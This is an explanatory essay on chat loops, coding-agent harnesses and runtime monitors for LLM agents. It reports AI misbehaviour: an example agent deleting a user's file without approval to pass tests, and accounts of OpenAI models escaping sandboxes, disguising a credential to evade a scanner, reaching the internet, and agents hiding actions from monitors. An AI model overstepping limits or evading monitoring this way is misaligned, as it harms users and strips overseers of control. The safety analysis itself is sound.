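The last row also explains the variation at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server as a whole can be deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests gives the same replies. Each user sees only their own request, so the effect of the others looks random.

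The number of model calls doesn't determine whether a program is transformational. The University of Illinois course page *Reasoning, agents, and related LLM-using tools* describes a chat program that makes two calls for each question, one to write an answer and one to check it for unwanted content. Nothing from outside enters between the two, so the pair is as transformational as either call alone. A longer version on the same page uses the model to pick three websites, downloads them and then makes more calls. It belongs in the table's second row because the download brings in outside input between calls.

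When a developer uses Anthropic's search tool, the response lists the searches the server ran. The developer can therefore tell which row applies, but only after the server has sent the queries.

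## A chat conversation

A chat program is a loop around the model call. It waits for the person to write a message, adds it to a transcript, and sends the whole transcript to the model. It then displays the reply, adds it to the transcript, and waits again. The program sends the whole transcript each time because the model keeps nothing between calls.

### Three turns about floor tiles

Suppose that someone asks how many tiles a floor of 4 by 3 metres needs. The model assumes that the tiles are 50 cm square and answers 48. The person writes that they are 25 cm square, and the model answers 192. The person then asks for the number without the one-metre square under the stove, and the model answers 176. With u for the person's messages and a for the model's replies, the program makes these calls:

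| Call | Text the program sends | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | a₁ (48 tiles) |
| 2 | u₁, a₁, u₂ | a₂ (192 tiles) |
| 3 | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃ | a₃ (176 tiles) |

The third message mentions neither the size of the floor nor the size of the tiles. A model that received only u₃ would have to guess both.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also writes the input to call t as Cₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ), and treats the reply as a random draw from a distribution that depends on Cₜ. In the terms used for the vending machine, the transcript is the state, the model supplies the step function, and the person is the environment.

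Call n sends 2n − 1 messages, so the first n calls send 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² messages, which is the sum from Pnueli's example. Three calls send nine messages, and fifty calls send 2,500.

### The four questions

Each call ends, but nothing in the loop marks the conversation as complete. The person stops writing, and could ask about grout a year later if the program still has the transcript and the context window has room.

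An input/output relation can define a good reply to a given transcript but not a good conversation, because the person's messages depend on the replies. If the model had first asked for the tile size, u₂ would have been an answer instead of a correction. The requirements for a conversation look more like those for an aircraft. "Once the person has given the tile size, every later count uses it" is a safety property, and "the person eventually gets the right number" is a liveness property.

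The conversation's state is in the transcript, outside the model. The model sets the pace within a reply, but the person sets the pace of the conversation, since the loop waits however long the next message takes. A slow reply is a nuisance, but its lateness doesn't make it wrong, whereas a correction to an aircraft's wing flaps is wrong if it comes late. The synchronous school would therefore call a chat interactive, like an operating system.

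A chat conversation as a whole is therefore reactive in Harel and Pnueli's sense, even if every call in it is transformational. This weakens one advantage of a program that stops, because the second call can read in the transcript how the person reacted to the first reply and try a different argument. A chat without tool calls is still a tool by Karnofsky's test, because it only reports. Like live navigation, it reports to a person and keeps running.

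### A state made of text

Anyone with access to the transcript can read the entire state of the conversation. They can also change a₁ into a question about the tile size, cut everything after u₁ and continue from there, or delete the whole transcript. They can copy it and continue each copy differently.

Engineers can restore the memory of a fighter aircraft's software to what it was ten seconds ago, but the aircraft will not return to where it was. Likewise, deleting a₁ from a chat does not make the person forget the number 48, and if they have already ordered 48 tiles, it doesn't cancel the order.

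Long conversations may not fit into the context window. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making them fit, which also reduces delay and cost. A common approach is to replace older messages with a summary. Many different histories then share the same state, which cannot happen when the state is the full transcript.

As with the vending machine, that works only if those histories should get the same replies from then on. Suppose the summary of the tile conversation is "floor of 12 square metres, tiles 25 cm square". This is enough for any question about the number of tiles. But it isn't enough if the person next asks how much skirting board to buy, because a floor of 4 by 3 metres needs 14 metres (ignoring the door) and one of 6 by 2 metres needs 16. The vending machine's designer knew all the possible inputs in advance, but a program that summarises a chat has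 to leave things out before it receives the next question, which may be about anything.

Memory across conversations adds to the state. The program saves notes about the person and puts some of them into the input of later calls. Mem0, for example, is an add-on that stores facts about a user and retrieves those that seem relevant. The model is still stateless, but a new conversation no longer begins with an empty state, so the same opening message can get different replies in March and April. Deleting a transcript may not delete the notes the program made from it.

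Some classifications of AI systems use memory to separate one type from another. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) puts the "stateless" text generator at level 0 of a six-level scale and a system with session memory at level 1. Yet its example of level 1, an email assistant with a consistent persona, has no memory beyond the current prompt. Both descriptions of level 1 can be true if the session memory is text that the program puts into the prompt. The same model can then be at either level, depending on the program around it.

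### The same information in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when a request arrives in pieces. Their 600 tasks, taken from existing tests, involved writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software services or table captions, solving school arithmetic problems, or summarising sets of about twenty documents.

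In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces, starting with the question of how long Jay needs and ending with the melting. Before the last piece arrives, the obvious answer is three hours.

Each model received every task in three forms: the original text in one message, the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces spread over several turns. In the third form, another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the person. It had the whole task, and at each turn it rephrased at most one piece, chosen to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations. When they checked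 several hundred by hand, they found that the simulation had made errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

Scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came over several turns. With the pieces as a list, they stayed at 95% of the original, so the splitting and rewording explain little of the drop. These are the scores, out of 100, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the test:

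| Task | Original message | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to services | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scoring favoured the longer conversations. Laban and colleagues' 2026 conference version explains that a conversation gets the score of its best answer, so a model could try again at every turn, while the single message allowed one attempt. This makes the specification a liveness property with a deadline, since a correct answer must appear at some point before the pieces run out. A model that answers three hours and then five gets full marks on the snowball problem, though a person who had acted on the first answer would have allowed too little time.

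### Lost ability and lost consistency

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is a model's score in its better runs, measured as the 90th percentile of ten runs on a task. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th. Suppose one model solves six of ten problems in every run and never solves the other four, while another solves each problem in six of its ten runs. Both average 60, but the first has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, and the second has 100 for both.

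Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving the better and worse runs of the same task about 50 points apart on average. Most of the loss was therefore in consistency, although the measure exaggerates this somewhat. If a model's successes on a task with only right and wrong answers fall from ten in ten runs to three, the measure counts the whole drop as unreliability and none of it as lost aptitude, though many people would call it a loss of ability too.

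Lowering the temperature to 0 hardly helped when the message was split into pieces over several turns. For GPT-4o, it reduced unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original message, but with the split message, unreliability stayed near 30 even when the simulated person's temperature was also 0. In a conversation, a one-token difference in an early reply can also change what the person writes next.

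Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. The two models tested that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

In a further test, the simulated person repeated all the pieces in one last message. The final call then contained everything in the single list, plus the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 for the list alone and 59.1 without the repetition. Since the last message was complete, the rest of the transcript must have kept the score down.

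GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse when the researchers split 31 tasks into two pieces, and using more pieces, up to eight, made little further difference. Translation was an exception, as both models translated a ten-sentence German document about as well two sentences at a time as all at once. Later sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

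### Editing the transcript as an experiment

Because the state is text, researchers can directly test the effect of the model's own replies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations of this kind, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite the last one. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.027 over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller sample, scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match each original reply's length, so the shorter transcript didn't cause the improvement.

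The gain is small compared with drops of 25 points or more out of 100. "Acknowledged" removes useful intermediate work along with the mistakes, and it leaves the person's requirements spread over several messages, which may itself be a problem.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single message. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, and models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, so chance may account for some of the improvements.

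Both experiments kept the person's messages fixed, like the car's videotape, although someone who had received "Acknowledged" in answer to a question would probably have written something different next. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the replies produced when the person's messages are fixed.

### Newer models, and tests that use one prompt

The models in the original experiment are now old, but newer ones still show the drop. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Liu and colleagues put the pieces in a more logical order, but GPT-5.2's average score over four tasks still fell from 91 to 48.5. (They print 92.7 instead of 91, but their task scores average 91.) DeepSeek V3.2's score, with reasoning switched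 on, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to missing information, and argue that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem alone. They add a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the first model answers. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9, while a summary gave 54.7 and Mem0 gave 56.5. The rewriting model is also given some general rules for rewriting, but its facts about the task come from the same transcript. If it can recover more than half of the loss, the transcript already contained the information and the answering model failed to use it.

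Training can also do more than they expect. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31%, then recovered 75 to 100% of it by training the models for such conversations, though the smallest model lost some of its performance on single messages. The drop therefore seems to come from how developers train models rather than from conversation itself. ICLR (2026), a leading machine learning conference, gave Laban and colleagues' work an outstanding paper award, and its committee pointed to a gap between most training data and how people use the models.

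Studies with other conversation designs also found drops, but these drops are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up questions may have been harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the grading model didn't have the results of earlier tool calls, so it may have marked down correct answers that reused them.

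A test with single prompts measures the step function only at the start of a conversation, when the transcript contains one complete request. People often bring the model into other states, with half a request and an early wrong answer in the transcript. Scores at the start don't predict scores in those states very well. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17.0 points on the patients' first questions but by only 8.8 two questions later. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models with and without document search, found that a much stronger model can lose its entire lead over the course of several turns. Anyone choosing a model for conversations therefore needs to test it in conversations. Simulated users are a reasonable start, but ones that never change their minds or give up are easier to deal with than many real users.

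Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. In the tile example, the new first message would contain the floor, the tile size and the stove, but not the mistaken 48. This works because a user can discard the chat's state and keep the useful part. It works less well if the program has saved the mistake in its memory.

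### Whether a model that only responds can be an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a chat model is not an autonomous agent. In their view, an agent has to produce and maintain itself, get its norms from what it needs to keep existing, and be the source of its own interaction with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to live, and it regulates its own movement.

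Barandiaran and Almendros write that ChatGPT fails the third condition because it is "fundamentally reactive", with no internal state and a reply that follows from the prompt. This is true of a single call to the model, which Harel and Pnueli would describe as transformational, but not of the conversation, which has the transcript as its state. Barandiaran and Almendros partly allow for this by comparing the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. He can still pursue a plan over several days, because he and his notes together have a memory.

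Part of the objection applies to the conversation. An ordinary chat program does nothing until the person writes, so the person starts every exchange. The person can also steer by ignoring a wrong answer or pointing it out, and Barandiaran and Almendros think this makes the pair much more tolerant of errors than a model working alone. The experiments with split tasks suggest that this tolerance depends on the person. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user in those experiments passively supplied facts and did not correct the model's assumptions.

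Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, also call chatbots reactive. They say chatbots differ from agents because they are isolated from their surroundings and depend on human input. But the human is part of the surroundings, so a chat that persuades someone to order 192 tiles has affected its environment, though only through that person.

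The other two conditions, that a system maintains itself and that its norms come from its own survival, don't depend on how many calls a program makes. Aircraft control software interacts throughout the flight and acts without waiting for a prompt, but it meets neither condition. Running a language model in a loop doesn't meet them either. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models would count as agents under theories that define the mind by information processing, so their conclusion depends on requiring something closer to life.

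## A coding agent that runs until its task is done

A coding agent runs on almost the same loop as a chat program, except that tools supply most of the input between model calls. Someone gives it a task, such as repairing a program that fails its tests. The model outputs a request to read a file, change some code or run a command, and the program around it carries out the request and includes the result in the next call. The run normally ends when the model's output contains no further requests.

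### The harness

Engineers call the ordinary program around the model the harness. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, defines an agentic language model as a model plus its harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps the state. Its main loop is short:

```
transcript = [instructions, task]
repeat at most 50 times:
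    reply = model(transcript)
    add reply to transcript
    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop and show reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = carry_out(tool call)
        add result to transcript
stop and report that the limit was reached
```

The line that calls the model is transformational, and the rest is ordinary code that lets the model choose the steps. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI agents that use tools*, contrasts this with traditional programming, in which a person must specify every step. Unlike a route planner, a coding agent can't display its whole plan in advance, because its fifth request may depend on the result of the fourth.

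The limit of 50 passes makes the loop end, provided that each model call and each tool call ends. A test program that waits for a key press will never end if nobody presses one, so the harness also needs a time limit for tool calls. The agent outlined on the University of Illinois course page has no limit on passes. At the start of each pass, the program asks a model whether the files meet the goal. It stops only if the answer is yes or if the model fails twice to write an action in a format the program can parse.

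Reaching the limit can do more damage here than in a single model call, where it only cuts the text short. An agent may reach its limit after deleting the old version of a file but before writing the new one. The project is then broken, and a second run starts from that state.

### Why an agent that ends is still reactive

Like a compiler, a coding agent stops on its own and delivers a result. But other people and programs can change the files it is working on while it runs. Suppose the agent reads `prices.py` at 10:00, and a colleague corrects the tax rate in that file at 10:04. At 10:06 the agent overwrites the whole file with its 10:00 copy plus its own fix, which erases the colleague's correction.

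A compiler can also read a file that someone is changing, but the agent writes to the files it reads. Its next input therefore depends on what it has just done, as the self-driving car's camera images did. The colleague reacts to the agent's changes too, perhaps by undoing them. So the agent is reactive, even though its whole purpose is to turn one task into one result. Lamport likewise classed concurrent programs as reactive when their processes interact.

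The agent's state is split between the transcript and files and online services, which can be inconsistent with each other. For example, at 10:05 the transcript still contains the old tax rate. Cutting the last ten messages from the transcript doesn't restore the files. The agent mostly sets its own pace, but the colleague doesn't wait for it, and a login that expires after an hour will expire even if the agent is still working.

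An engineer can make the same agent transformational by isolating it. The agent gets a copy of the project in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace with no network connection and no other users. When the agent finishes, the engineer takes out the changed code and discards the rest. All the input is present at the start, and every tool call affects only things inside the sandbox. The agent is transformational only if nothing gets in or out of the sandbox during the run, though, and many tasks require things a sandbox blocks, such as downloading a library or posting a result.

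### Six events and a missing file

Suppose Ana's project has 40 tests, two of which fail, and she asks an agent without a sandbox to make all 40 pass.

| Event | What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the failing tests and the function they test | the function has a wrong date format |
| 2 | corrects the function | the project contains the new version |
| 3 | runs the tests | they break off because the disk is full |
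| 4 | deletes `photos.zip` from a folder outside the project | the disk has 6 GB free |
| 5 | runs the tests again | all 40 pass |
| 6 | reports that the task is done | the run ends |

The run passes a check of its result, which runs the 40 tests and compares the old function with the new one. But the run breaks the rule "never delete a file without prior approval" at event 4, and no later event can change that.

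One could try to rescue the check of the result by including the whole disk in it. The missing photos would then show up. But the final disk still doesn't settle whether the agent kept the rule, as a comparison of four possible runs makes clear:

| Run | Tests at the end | `photos.zip` at the end | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletes without asking | pass | gone | broken |
| asks, Ana agrees, deletes | pass | gone | kept |
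| deletes, then asks, and Ana agrees | pass | gone | broken |
| asks, Ana refuses, agent gives up | unfinished | still there | kept |

The top three runs leave the disk in the same state, so a check of the final disk has to accept all three or reject all three. Adding a complete log of requests and approvals to the output would let the check tell them apart, but the log records behaviour, so the check would no longer be about the result alone. The last run keeps the rule but is no use to Ana, like the ejection seat that never fires, because she needs the agent to satisfy both the rule and the tests.

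Checking only at the end also comes too late for the photos. The harness could have held up event 4 until Ana answered.

Training can make this worse. Varoquaux describes how developers train agents by trial and error, reinforcing the sequences of steps that end in success. If developers graded Ana's run by its tests alone, they would reward event 4 along with the rest.

### Stating the rule exactly

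In temporal logic, the rule for any file f is

□(delete(f) ⇒ ◆approve(f))

where □ means "always", as before, and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". It is a safety property, and the recording up to event 4 is enough to prove a violation.

A monitor, a program that checks this rule during a run, is a small reactive system with a simple step function. Its state is the set of files whose deletion Ana has approved, which starts empty. An approval adds a file to the set. When the agent is about to delete a file, the monitor allows the deletion if the file is in the set and blocks it otherwise. In Ana's run, the set is still empty at event 4.

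Even this rule leaves open how many deletions one approval covers. If Ana approves the deletion of `photos.zip` and a new file with the same name appears an hour later, the formula allows the agent to delete that one too. If she meant to approve only one deletion, the monitor has to remove the file from the set after the first deletion.

It is also easy to write the wrong formula. For example, □(delete(f) ⇒ ◇approve(f)) is well-formed temporal logic, but it uses the symbol for "eventually" instead of the one for "earlier", so it accepts the run in which Ana agrees only after the photos are gone.

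*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and uses a version of temporal logic for finite runs. This makes some liveness properties easier to check. "The tests eventually pass" is undecided at event 3, when a monitor can report only that they haven't passed yet, and becomes true at event 5. If the tests had never passed, the end of the run would have proved the property false, whereas a monitor could never prove it false in a run that has no end.

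*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which a main agent divides a task among other agents and tools. Sixteen concern the main agent and 14 the stages of each sub-task. In the paper's example, a user asks for a budget and an investment of $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third invests the money. A safety property prohibits the third agent from investing before the second has finished, and a liveness property requires that the user eventually get a response.

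Their notation also covers the different ways a run could continue. A means "on every possible continuation" and E means "on at least one", while G and F mean "always" and "eventually". AG(request → AF response) requires that every request eventually gets a response, however the run continues. EF(response) requires only that a response is possible, so a recording of a single run without a response could not disprove it.

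Some of these properties are hard for any main agent to guarantee. One requires every call to an outside tool to succeed eventually, but that depends on somebody else's server, so it makes more sense as an assumption about the environment. Another requires the main agent to start every sub-task before it responds. On its own, this would let the agent report an investment that hasn't gone through yet.

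The safety properties for the main agent cover coordination, such as whether a tool has passed validation and whether earlier sub-tasks are complete. An agent could satisfy them all and still delete Ana's photos, using a validated file tool at the right point in the sequence. Allegrini and colleagues wanted properties that fit every kind of task, so somebody still has to add the ones that matter for Ana's computer. They also left checking the properties against real code to future work.

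### Checking a rule before each action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small language for rules that a harness checks while an agent runs. A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they are all true. A rule for Ana could look like this:

```
rule @ask_before_deleting
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
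```

The trigger is the moment before the agent runs Python code. The condition is a function that returns true if the code contains a destructive command, in which case the harness pauses and Ana decides. Other rules can stop the run, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider its plan. AgentSpec connects to the loop before a tool call, after its result and when the agent declares the task finished. A rule about the final tests would go in the last of these places.

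This version of Ana's rule needs no memory of earlier approvals, because the harness gets her approval just before each deletion, but she also has to answer a question about every temporary file. With a more elaborate condition, the harness could search the record of the run for an earlier approval.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a coding agent with RedCode-Exec, a set of risky requests in 25 categories of 30 each. They wrote a rule for each category, counted how often the agent was about to run code and how often a rule caught it, and then inspected the caught programs themselves. These are some of the categories, with totals added up from all 25:

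| Category | Agent about to run code | Caught by a rule | Harmless on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing untrusted software | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Writing risky content into files | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Side-channel weakness | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Duplicate key in a list | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting sensitive files | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 25 categories | 422 | 333 | 58 |

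Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught more than 90% of risky programs, but the totals work out to 79%. The difference seems to come from two categories, duplicate keys and missing default cases, in which the agent ran code 58 times but never included the flaw the request called for. Without those 58 programs, the rate is 91%. About one in six of the programs the rules caught were harmless.

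The row with zeros matters most for Ana. The agent tested refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the experiment didn't test the rule against deletion. Those requests were also openly harmful, whereas Ana's agent deleted things without being asked, as a step towards something harmless.

In a simulated household, rules stopped a robot arm from completing any of the dangerous tasks in ten categories. Without the rules, it had completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category. One rule let it pour water only on listed objects, which included houseplants but not laptops. The arm's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

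Checking the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds. Asking a person takes much longer. If Ana needs a minute to answer, the run becomes more than three times as long.

### Who writes the rules, and which events they cover

Someone has to write a rule for each danger and a function that recognises it. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's model o1 do this, giving it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some failed because they covered only what the examples contained. A rule to protect important configuration files, for instance, covered only the files and folders named in the examples, and such a list would be unlikely to include Ana's photos.

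Other rules the model wrote were too broad. One banned the household robot from pouring anything anywhere, so it could no longer water plants. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while human-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's speed limits for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Language models in general have trouble translating requirements into formal logic. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2% of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Most had valid syntax, which makes the errors hard to notice, as with the two formulas about approval. If the formula is wrong, a monitor gives people a false sense of security even when it enforces the formula perfectly.

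A rule also works only on events the monitor can observe. `is_destructive_cmd` examines the text of the code the agent is about to run. If Ana's project already contains a clean-up script that deletes large files, the agent's code may only start that script, and the rule doesn't apply. Monitoring the file system would reveal the deletion, but not necessarily who ordered it. Online services are even harder to monitor, since the harness may have access to the agent's request but not to what the service does with it. Wang and colleagues say their method extends to any field in which one can monitor the relevant events.

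Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it finishes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues measure the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and breaks a rule in 20 of those 60, its rate is 40%. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. The safe success rate still stayed below 5% in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Ana's agent could likewise respond to a block on `photos.zip` by deleting her music.

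This seems at odds with the household robot, which lost only four points on safe tasks. But that experiment kept safe and dangerous tasks separate, so the robot never had to find a safe way to complete a task after a rule blocked its first attempt. The transaction result comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade for certainty to seven of the nine main claims in their survey, most of which rest on only one or two studies. They still rank enforcing safety over whole plans, instead of single actions, among the most important open problems.

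### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case much like Ana's. OpenAI had given limited internal access to a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the results on GitHub.

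The model had found a real improvement, which would have passed a check of the result. But submitting it broke the instruction, and OpenAI couldn't undo the consequences. Although OpenAI closed the submission quickly, other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

A rule about one kind of event, posting anywhere except Slack, would cover that incident. It is harder to write a rule for another incident, in which the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem and a scanner blocked it because it recognised a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome. A temporal rule can refer to several events, for example "after a block, don't try the same thing again", but someone has to define "the same thing"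 so that it includes an attempt disguised to look different.

OpenAI paused access to the model, developed new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. The monitor doesn't need a list of every forbidden file, but it can't offer the guarantee that a fixed rule gives for the events the rule covers.

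When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gave no rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One missed action was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end on its machine. The command was harmless in its result because it timed out before taking effect, but it would still have counted under a rule about commands. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

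### "Tool-use (defined broadly)"

Later measures at OpenAI depended more directly on whether a model could use tools. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused work in research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI later allowed a more restricted way of executing code.

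OpenAI also began to require monitoring of its more capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern comes up, and that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Half an hour may be soon enough to stop a long attack, but a deletion takes less than a second, so only a check beforehand can prevent it.

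In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause on inference, which means running a trained model, applies only to inference with tool use, so it doesn't cover a model that only answers. It isn't clear whether "with tool-use" also limits the pause on training and evaluation.

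This wording comes close to the distinction between answering and interacting, because tools can bring in new input and change things before a run ends. But a broad definition of tool use would include a model that uses only a calculator, which is transformational. The wording also leaves out a chat without tools, which is reactive because the person keeps responding. A broad definition makes sense for the security problem OpenAI was addressing, since even a tool that only fetches web pages can be used to send information out.

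The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and internal inference on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had blocked internet access. Training runs without internet access are closer to the isolated copy of Ana's project, where an agent can use tools freely because nothing outside can change during the run or be harmed by it.

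OpenAI tested that isolation by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying no route exists.

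On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a rule about deletions can't work on a deletion that never reaches the monitor. OpenAI told both organisations that it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

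## An assistant that runs without end

Ana's coding agent can stop once the tests pass, but an assistant that watches an inbox is never finished, because another message can always arrive. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, can do this kind of work. Its owner chooses a language model and writes to it through ordinary chat services. A program called the Gateway connects the model to those services, to tools and to saved notes. It also starts the model at set times, even when nobody has written.

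OpenClaw used to call these timed wakings heartbeats. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how they worked in February 2026. Every 30 minutes by default, the Gateway prompted the model to go through a checklist and report anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the model returned a fixed phrase, which the Gateway didn't pass on to the owner.

OpenClaw has since merged heartbeats into a general scheduler for "automations". According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first-time setup creates one job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes. The owner can change, disable or delete it. Each job can have private notes, which the model receives as input at every run and can rewrite.

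### Which parts end

The whole arrangement is one more loop around the coding agent's loop:

```
repeat without end:
    wait until a job is due or a message arrives
    input = the job or message, plus the saved notes
    run the agent loop on the input
    save the notes
```

Everything below the waiting line normally ends:

| Part | What ends it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | the end token or the length limit | text |
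| One run, with its tool calls | a reply without tool calls, or a time limit | transcript, notes, changed files |
| A repeating job | the owner, or repeated errors | a history of its runs |
| The Gateway | somebody shuts it down | the jobs and their notes, in a database |

The scheduler runs inside the Gateway, "not inside the model", according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*. It stores its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. A scheduled run with its own session is limited to 60 minutes unless the owner sets a different limit. For other runs, OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default limit of 48 hours for each attempt with a model. If that attempt fails and OpenClaw switches to a backup model, the 48 hours start again. Setting this limit to 0 removes it.

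The endlessness therefore comes from a few lines of ordinary code. A better or worse model in the middle wouldn't change it.

The assistant as a whole is reactive on all four questions. It doesn't end by itself, and it has no final output to check against an input/output relation. Its state is spread over notes, transcripts, files and the job database. The clock and the people who write to it set its pace. It can act without a message from anyone, as Harel's watch chimes on the hour, so writers on chatbots would call it proactive. But each model call inside it still needs a prompt, and the scheduler supplies some of those prompts. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in another assistant, Hermes, where the timed prompt enters the conversation as an ordinary user message.

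The saved notes matter more here than in a chat. Shapira and colleagues' agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and OpenClaw put those instructions into the input of every turn. A wrong sentence in one reply may do little harm, but a wrong sentence in the notes goes back into the input every time the agent wakes, until somebody removes it.

### Short requests that became permanent processes

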